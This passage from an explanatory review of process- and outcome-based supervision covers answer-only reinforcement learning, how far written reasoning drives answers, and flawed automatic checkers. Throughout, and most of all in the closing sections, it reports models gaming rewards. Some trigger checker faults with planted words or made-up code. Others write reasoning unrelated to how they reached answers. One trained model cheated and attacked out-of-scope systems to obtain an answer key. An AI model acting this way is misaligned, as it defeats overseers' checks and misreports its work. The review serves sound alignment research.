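Roll-outs produce noisy labels. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 20% of attempts to finish it succeed. All eight attempts will fail about 17% of the time, giving the correct step a bad label. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects the error and reaches the right answer in 10% of attempts. At least one of the eight will succeed about 57% of the time, giving the wrong step a good label. Requiring more successes would catch more wrong steps but also reject more correct ones, and the Qwen team found that performance got worse as they raised the requirement.

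Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, also doesn't suit roll-out scores. A roll-out score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so it already takes into account everything written so far. If that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.95 over a good solution, the product is 0.33, even though the solution is very likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked best for these reward models. They noted that this moves away from the original purpose, because the reward model then mostly scores the result.

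To address this, they had a language model check the same solutions and kept only those where the two methods agreed on the mistake's location. This removed about 60% of the data, but the rest was much better for training than the full set of roll-out labels. The team's final reward model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while Qwen's answer-trained reward model of the same size scored 38.9. But when the models were used to pick from eight solutions, their results were almost equal, at 69.3% and 68.9%. Three years earlier, Uesato and colleagues had similarly found that step labels helped much more with the steps than with the answers.

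### Step checking as a by-product

More recent work has revisited their surprising finding about answer labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes out its thoughts about a solution, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. The judge earns a reward only if this verdict is right. The researchers never told it whether its step labels were right, but training should still reinforce careful checking because it tends to produce better verdicts.

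Training on only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above that of Qwen's much larger reward model. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 without any training as a judge.

The written checking was essential. Training improved a related model's step labels by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts before labelling, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't. Even with written checking, one older model's step labels improved and then got worse while its final verdicts kept improving. Fan and colleagues think it had learned to guess whether a solution was wrong without locating the mistake. Gains were also smaller for judging agents that use tools, where a task can fail because the agent left out something necessary, even though no single step is clearly wrong.

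Some researchers are trying to label steps without people or answer keys. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, still call reliable step labels a central bottleneck. Many language models are divided into sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Deng and colleagues use the strength and steadiness of the router's choices to measure confidence in each step, and train a reward model to predict that measure. Other models solved about 1.5 percentage points more problems when this reward model picked the step to rewrite than when the better of two other automatic methods did. The researchers did not compare it with human labels. A model can also be confident in a wrong step, so these labels may miss the mistakes that matter most.

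### When each kind of feedback suits

Uesato and colleagues suggest as a general rule that feedback on outcomes suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and feedback on process suits the rest. A chip designer, for example, can measure a layout's power use and area directly, and nobody needs to understand why the layout works. But if a model answers a factual question, a reader who can't see its sources has little reason to rely on the answer, even if it is right. Process also matters in teaching, where the steps are often what the student needs to learn.

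"Complete" is the hardest part of the rule to meet. An answer key for grade-school maths is very reliable, but it is incomplete for a tutor, because a solution can claim that there are two days in a day and still be marked correct if its final answer is right. The rule also works only if someone can tell good steps from bad ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that for process feedback to compete in general, people will need to understand more, through training, expert help or AI assistance.

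They also doubt that their results would hold outside maths. Bad reasoning in maths usually leads to wrong answers, so rewarding correct answers indirectly discourages it. In other settings, bad behaviour can help a model get a good result. For example, an assistant rewarded for high satisfaction scores might earn them by manipulating its users.

### The safety case for supervising process

That concern is central to the argument of *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote earlier the same year at Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning. They describe a spectrum from systems that break a task into steps people can understand, with supervision of each step, to systems that developers optimise as a whole for the final result.

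The two argue that people often trust work because of how it was done. Engineers had no earlier telescopes of the same kind to learn from, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold properly because they understood the plan and the parts. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from the layers of sediment around them, and can't check the date against a known answer.

Stuhlmüller and Byun make two arguments from this, one of which is about which abilities AI will gain. Outcome data is plentiful for tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, but scarce or missing for long-range forecasts, government policy and research on AI safety. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at the tasks with quick results sooner than at the others, which are where they think society will most need help.

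The other argument is that rewarding measured results can be dangerous. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward a measurable substitute. As systems become more capable, corrupting the measurement may become easier for them than doing the work, for instance by tampering with sensors or institutions. If people approve each step because they understand it, and nobody rewards the system for what the measurement later shows, the system has no incentive to corrupt it.

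Uesato and colleagues give a milder example, in which an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction may learn to shift their preferences towards things that are easier to provide. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant might still change their preferences, but it gets no extra reward for doing so. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* reports that the writer Holden Karnofsky, who also promoted the idea, credited it mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano. A newer name for the idea is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The optimization is "myopic" because the reward for an action doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, though the person approving the action can still think ahead.

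The maths experiments support only part of this case. They show that people can label steps well enough to train a good judge model, and that attention to steps reduces bad reasoning behind right answers. They can't show that process supervision works where there are no outcomes to check, because the researchers relied on an answer key throughout. The forecasting tournament is closer to the tasks Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind, and there readers' ratings were a poor guide to whether a particular forecast was right. Process supervision removes a model's incentive to tamper with the final measurement, but the model still has an incentive to impress whoever judges the steps. If supervisors can't recognise a good step, rewarding the steps they approve of could teach the model to be convincing, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

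Stuhlmüller and Byun saw a different difficulty, which was that a developer can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by optimising the whole system for it, and the separate steps then gradually lose their meaning. They noted that systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and that the leading laboratories were better equipped to train on outcomes than to collect feedback on process. In 2022 they thought either approach could still prevail. Since then, checking individual steps has remained important in formal proofs, but most open reasoning models have learned from final answers alone.

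## What answer-only rewards do to written reasoning

The success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, set off a surge of research on answer-only training in 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began by training a version called R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning to a language model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it any worked solutions. Each response could earn one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

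Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. During training, it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in the released model, R1, the researchers trained it on thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. An intermediate version trained on the readable examples scored only 59.0% on AIME, but after further training the released model scored 79.8%.

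### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

Guo and colleagues decided against using any reward models for maths, programming and logic. They had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit reward models, and that retraining the reward models takes more computation. They also objected to scoring individual reasoning steps. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. They also thought that a model would inevitably learn to exploit any learned step scorer.

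These objections come from early setbacks, which the researchers say don't rule the method out. They did find step scores useful for ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used them.

DeepSeek still needed reward models for general questions with no answer key. Its helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The researchers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

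An AIME score depends only on the final answer, which is a whole number, so it can't show whether R1-Zero's reasoning became more correct or whether the model relied on that reasoning.

### Two measures of whether the reasoning matters

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) designed two measures to test how answer-only training affects reasoning.

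The first, *causal importance*, is based on cutting the reasoning short. The researchers keep only the first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its original answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average the difference over every possible cut:

Causal importance = (1/T) × the sum of JS(pₖ, p_T) for k = 1 to T

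JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it equals H((pₖ + p_T)/2) − ½[H(pₖ) + H(p_T)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability p. JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0% and the other 100%. The table shows the calculation for two made-up models with only four cuts each.

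| Share of reasoning kept | Model that works out the answer halfway through | Model that had the answer from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 75% | 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| **Causal importance** | **0.36** | **0.003** |

The second measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The response scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Reasoning can pass this test with some necessary steps missing, as the researchers acknowledge, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

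### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of exercises that a program can score. The tasks included small sudokus, ciphers, geometry problems and number-grid rotations. For each task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 examples.

Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short barely affected the answer. Each measure fell on slightly fewer than half the tasks, which supports the paper's title but not the stronger claim that answer-only training usually makes reasoning worse.

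On geometry problems, the trained model calculated slopes and then the point where two lines met. On tasks that involved transforming a grid of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model of about the same size, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only the placeholder text from its instructions, "reasoning process here".

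Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

The researchers suspected that the model didn't need written reasoning for many of the tasks, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copy that reasoned was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the copy that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

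On many tasks, the model could find the answer without writing anything useful, so useful reasoning earned no extra reward. The scores could therefore have fallen even if the model wasn't hiding its real reasoning. Someone monitoring the model on those tasks would still learn very little from what it wrote.

The same training worked much better on the hardest level of MATH, the set of competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Since accuracy rose by only 45 points, a 50-point gain is probably not a sharp threshold.

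Neither measure depends on whether the steps are true, though. One MATH problem asks for the area of a region that is a square with an area of 4.5. The researchers reproduce a solution from after training in which the model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. This solution is longer and more detailed than the one from before training, and a reader could easily recover the answer from it, but it is a clear case of trace error.

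### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried showing the model good reasoning. They picked eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and used OpenAI's o3-mini to write worked solutions. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then gave it the same answer-only training as before.

| Worked solutions | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
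|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of them. Even a few dozen examples made a big difference. This fits the earlier finding by Uesato and colleagues that models had much lower trace error if they imitated human-written solutions before training on right answers.

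The other remedy, which needs no worked solutions, adds one of the two measures to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only training. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tried a stricter version that deletes any paraphrase of the question, and the scores still improved.

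However, an answer can depend on reasoning that makes no sense. One model, rewarded for the causal importance of its reasoning, had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It wrote two long lists of unexplained numbers and answered 557.

A separate group, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found a more serious problem with rewarding causal importance. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two tasks and tested it on five others. It got 37.0% right before training, 41.8% after answer-only training, 34.2% when the reward also included causal importance, and 43.8% when it included sufficiency instead. The researchers found that rewards based on cutting or corrupting the reasoning can make it less informative and discourage exploration and self-correction. One possible reason, judging from the formula, is that anything the model writes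 after settling on an answer lowers its average score, so the reward penalises double-checking.

An alternative reward is based on shuffling the lines of the reasoning and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes. Shuffling keeps every step, so a drop should show that the answer depended on the order of the argument. With this reward, accuracy on the five new tasks was 46.8%. When a planted hint changed the model's answer, its reasoning mentioned using the hint 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the best of the other rewards.

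### Small models and easy puzzles

Qwen2.5-3B is much smaller than DeepSeek's model, and Yu and colleagues allowed it only 1,024 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek allowed at least 32,768. Model size seems to matter. With 1.5 billion parameters, most tasks ended with low sufficiency and low causal importance. With 7 billion, more tasks ended with higher sufficiency, though causal importance was still close to zero on some.

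Other researchers have also had trouble with small models. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Another 7-billion-parameter model, which specialised in maths, did improve. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that answer-only training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes in derivations, copying and arithmetic more than training on worked reasoning did. Models with 3 billion parameters kept to the same strategy even after four times as much training.

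But large models also write reasoning they don't need, at least on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly tested recall, the researchers could often read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult questions that needed several steps, the models seemed to be working the answer out. Stopping the reasoning early saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy.

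Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models from several families often settle on an answer in a single step, well before their reasoning ends. A low causal importance score can therefore also mean that the model needed only the first part of its reasoning.

Neither of these studies compared a model before and after answer-only training, so they can't show what the training changed. They suggest that the ease of the puzzles limits how far the 40-task result generalizes at least as much as the model's size does. The result probably applies to large models on questions that are easy for them, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a question is hard for the model.

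### The argument that correct answers favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that answer-only training improves reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied human approval.) Their proof's main assumption is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

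Suppose 30% of a model's solutions have correct reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Training usually subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives solutions with correct reasoning about +1.0 on average and flawed ones about −0.4. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common.

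The size of this effect depends on how often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. If it did so 80% of the time, the averages would be only +0.19 and −0.08. If it succeeded more often than correct reasoning, because of a shortcut or a faulty answer check, training would favour flawed reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

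Even when the assumption holds, the proof applies only to averages. A flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. The argument also applies to anything else that tends to accompany right answers. The researchers use it to explain why R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer, since long solutions are right more often than short ones.

The experiment by Wen, Liu and colleagues addressed a puzzle from earlier work. Given enough attempts at each problem, a base model often solves as many problems as the version trained on answers. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes existing solutions more frequent, but Wen, Liu and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

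They therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with a version trained with answer-only rewards. The base model caught up after enough attempts when only the answer counted, but when the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of maths problems and absent on a set that included a lot of physics.

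The researchers couldn't check so many solutions by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems. The judge had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so its verdicts might be biased toward the trained model's style.

They also repeated the training themselves and tracked its progress. Among solutions with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model was getting nearly every easy training question right, a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, the share of right answers grew faster than the share of those answers with correct reasoning.

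Other studies have also found that reasoning improves but some mistakes remain. Samineni (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, found that training on answers reduced errors within individual steps, most of all on problems that only the trained model could solve, but warned that a solution without such errors can still be invalid as a whole. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning improved substantially on problems the model could learn but stayed poor on problems it could not, even in solutions with the right answer. One would expect the proof's assumption to be weakest on the problems the model could not learn.

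Human judges in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) read solutions to 100 problems that four small models had all answered correctly. The judges didn't know which model had written each solution. For the model with standard answer-only training, 32% of the solutions contained errors that it never corrected. This shows how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers can still come with flawed reasoning after such training, but not whether the training made the reasoning better or worse.

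### When a judge has to check the steps

The judge model from Fan and colleagues, which learned to find wrong steps from rewards for its verdicts alone, is another kind of evidence for answer-only training. The researchers also proved a result about when to expect this. It sets a minimum for how much the judge's written thoughts must reveal about which steps are correct. In bits, the minimum is:

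(uncertainty about the verdict before writing) − (uncertainty from the judge's remaining errors) − (uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if every step label were known)

Suppose the judge starts with no idea whether a solution is right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After writing out its thoughts, it is wrong 10% of the time, so at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Knowing which steps were correct would leave only 0.1 bits. The written thoughts must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

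If the judge could already guess the verdict correctly 90% of the time before writing, the first term would fall to 0.47, the minimum would drop below zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The theorem also guarantees nothing if training fails to make the verdicts accurate, or if correct steps don't determine whether the work succeeded, as in the tool-using tasks where the judge improved less.

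The researchers also found that the judge needs to be able to reason well before training. Qwen2.5-7B, the older model, eventually got worse at labeling steps, but a version that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning improved at both step labels and verdicts and kept its gains. Similarly, in the first remedy that Yu and colleagues tried, good examples before training made useful reasoning much more likely to survive training.

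The theorem is about judges, and it doesn't carry over directly to models that solve problems. A judge usually has to look for mistakes in the steps to reach a good verdict, but a solver can recall the answer or find a shortcut, and then write steps that have nothing to do with how it got the answer.

### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

They don't.

| Study | Whose reasoning | What the researchers measured | What that can miss |
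|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | A model solving problems | Whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and whether a reader could recover it | Whether the steps are true |
| Wen, Liu and colleagues | A model solving problems | Whether the reasoning behind a right answer is correct | Whether the model used it |
| Fan and colleagues | A model judging solutions | Whether it finds the first wrong step | Whether solvers reason better |

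A model that remembers that the shirt costs $24 and then writes out correct arithmetic would pass the test that Wen, Liu and colleagues used, but score close to zero on causal importance. The triangle solution could fail that test but do well on both measures from Yu and colleagues. Answer-only training can therefore make reasoning more correct on some problems and less important to the answer on others, so both groups' findings can be right.

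The results also suggest that answer-only rewards improve written reasoning when a model needs that reasoning to find the answer. Reasoning improved on AIME problems and the hardest MATH problems, where a model has little chance of finding the answer without working it out. It often got worse on puzzles that a small model could learn to solve directly. The first term in the theorem from Fan and colleagues describes the same condition for judges. The pattern is not established, because none of these studies applied all the measures to one model while varying the difficulty of its problems.

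Developers can test whether a model needs written reasoning for their tasks by training a second copy to answer without it, as Yu and colleagues did. If the second copy does just as well, the first copy's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its answers.

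## When the automatic check accepts wrong work

A check that grades every final answer correctly can still miss unsound steps, and many checks also misgrade final answers. A maths checker may reject "0.5" because the answer key lists "1/2", and a short set of tests may pass a program that fails on other inputs.

Two error rates describe such a check. Let *a* be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it rejects a right one. If a share *c* of a model's answers are right, then *c*(1 − *b*) of all its answers are right and accepted, and (1 − *c*)*a* are wrong and accepted. Each accepted answer earns 1, so:

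Average reward = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + (1 − a − b)c

Suppose 40% of the answers are right, *a* is 10% and *b* is 5%. The average reward is 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.44. Right answers contribute 0.38 of this and wrong answers 0.06, so about 14% of the rewarded answers are wrong. On harder problems, where only 5% of the answers are right, the same check gives an average reward of about 0.14, and two-thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong.

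### Which mistakes checkers make

Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models doing the same job mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had a false-rejection rate (*b*) of 10.4% and a false-acceptance rate (*a*) of zero. For a language model, *b* was 16.2% and *a* was 33.6%.

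*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that a model's published accuracy also depends on the checker's configuration, which researchers almost never report. It cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

Tests for programs usually err by accepting wrong programs, because they cover only a few inputs. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, which is often good evidence that the program is wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a training method for checks like these, which can expose some wrong answers but can't confirm right ones.

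### Errors that stay constant

If *a* and *b* stay the same throughout training, they mostly weaken the signal. In the example above, a right answer earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.10. The gap is 0.85, or 1 − *a* − *b*, compared with 1 for a perfect check. Training compares answers to the same question, so it still favours the right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* that the model learns if 1 − *a* − *b* is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect check. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. Their experiments on Python tasks showed the same turning point at zero.

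In theory, a model trained with a positive gap eventually becomes as accurate as one trained with a perfect check, but real training stops sooner. In these experiments, accuracy ended at about 15% or 16% with a gap of 0.3, compared with 20.8% with a perfect check.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Random reversals also don't closely imitate the errors of a real checker, which tends to repeat the same mistake on the same answer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which randomly reversed test results in code training, acknowledges that its controlled experiments don't model these repeated mistakes.

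### Errors a model can seek out

A persistent mistake is more dangerous because the model can learn to trigger it. The reward formula still holds at any moment, but *a* changes as the model's answers change. If *a* rose from 10% to 90% while the share of right answers fell from 40% to 10%, the average reward would roughly double, from 0.44 to about 0.9.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added faults like this to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy ended at 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

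The two rewarded words led to different habits. With the first fault, the model began its response with "Certainly!" and then did the arithmetic much as before. Its accuracy improved until nearly every response earned the reward, which left it little to learn from. With the second, the model wrote Python code it couldn't run and made up the result. Rewarding the word also rewarded this habit, and the model lost its ability to do the arithmetic.

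A checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much it would harm the model's accuracy. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the accuracy of models trained with it levelled off. Another accepted near misses in only one direction. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because it pushed them towards consistently high or low answers.

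Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm than wrongly accepting them. When a checker rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model kept answering in English and got past the language detector by adding repetitive words.

Egashira and colleagues chose which faults to plant, but models also find faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language model was the judge, and 94% of the outputs from the model being trained became "Thought Process:".

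### An experiment with leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of natural faults in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds roughly a hundred more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks, basing the reward on the original tests in one setup and only on the extra tests in the other. The setups were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the standard for judging it before seeing any results.

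False positives, which here are programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, made up 8.82% of all attempts and about 15% of rewarded ones. (The paper in one place calls 8.82% a share of rewarded attempts, but its other figures fit only a share of all attempts.)

The extra tests also have faults, so some of these programs were correct. Zhang checked all 2,821 against written rules and confirmed that 1,342, or 48%, were wrong. The uncertainty range is 36% to 61% because the errors cluster in particular tasks. The figure was 69% under an earlier version of the rules and fell as Zhang excluded more cases where the tests were faulty. For two other small models, the figures were 45% and 63%.

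The leaky tests raised the average reward by 8.4 percentage points but hardly affected what the model could do. On 292 tasks unseen during training, the version trained with the extra tests was 0.2 points better. With 95% confidence, the gap was below 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

Zhang attributes the extra reward to mistakes that the model already made before training and kept making, some of which the weak tests accepted. On this account, the model did not learn to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is too small a change to count as growth. Untrained models produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. In the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.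 Zhang labels this explanation exploratory, but a preregistered follow-up of 800 steps on the two other models also found no growth. The follow-up was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of those models.

These faults did little harm, while "python" ruined a model, probably because a gap in MBPP's tests lets through only particular wrong programs on one task, whereas "python" worked on every question. Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern in the studies they surveyed, where the damage depended less on how often a checker erred than on whether the model could find the error and reproduce it. Still, Zhang's models were small and the tasks short, and a more capable model might find tricks that work across many tasks.

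Developers can also look for leaky tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

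### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

Zhang could see the false positives because MBPP+ supplied a second set of tests. A developer with only the original check would have seen the reward rise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses mathematically what that developer can know. They assume for simplicity that the check never rejects a right answer, so *b* is zero.

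Let *p* be the share of answers that the check accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is *p*, and the share of right answers is *p*(1 − *q*). Training pushes *p* up, but correctness falls whenever:

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is how much correctness falls because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is how much it rises because the check accepts more answers. For example, if *p* rises from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 20% to 40%, the share of right answers falls from 40% to 36%.

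Two effects can push *q* up. First, accepted errors earn reward, so the more common they already are, the more strongly training reinforces them. Second, a change that makes right answers more likely relative to rejected ones may increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more. This second effect can also work in reverse and reduce the share of errors. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

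The developer's record of training contains the questions, the model's answers and the check's verdicts. If the check gives the same verdicts, training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. No monitoring program that uses only this record can tell these two cases apart, however much data it has. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer right answers.

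The proof rules out guarantees, although developers may still notice a problem. Someone who reads the answers and knows the subject has information that isn't in the verdicts. But people can miss errors too, as the raters of models trained to win approval did.

### Auditing a sample

Developers can get the missing information by auditing some accepted answers, which means checking them with a more reliable method. Moya and colleagues use the results to adjust each training update so that it pushes the model away from the errors the audit found. They remove any part of this adjustment that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate is growing. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if wrong accepted answers become less common while the acceptance rate keeps growing, right answers must become more common.

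The researchers tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to rules. The check looked only at the last two digits. Each question included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of right answers, wrong answers that passed the check, and answers that failed it.

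| Audits during training | Right answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A random quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| All accepted answers | 97.2% |

Without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, almost all of them wrong. Auditing only a quarter worked, which is encouraging, especially since the mathematical guarantee assumes that audits cover every accepted error. But the conditions were favourable. The audits contained no mistakes, and the task had one obvious shortcut, so an audited error was probably typical of the others.

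Egashira and colleagues tried a related remedy, replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs where accuracy had levelled off, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

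Audits also need an auditor who can recognise the errors. In a separate exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge programs without running them. Given a correct program and a false positive from a small model, it would rank the correct one higher about 89% of the time. For programs it had written itself, the figure was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, also did poorly on DeepSeek's programs. This suggests that a stronger model's errors are harder for any judge to spot, though the evidence comes from only two judges.

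### Passing tests without doing the task

Large models can learn to exploit real checks. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe training a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's own training environments, which they knew a model could pass without doing the task as intended. The model learned to cheat. In simulated security exercises, it also attacked systems outside the permitted scope to get an answer key, which the version from before this training never did. The trained model behaved well in tests without a clear grader, so ordinary behavioural tests could easily have missed the problem.

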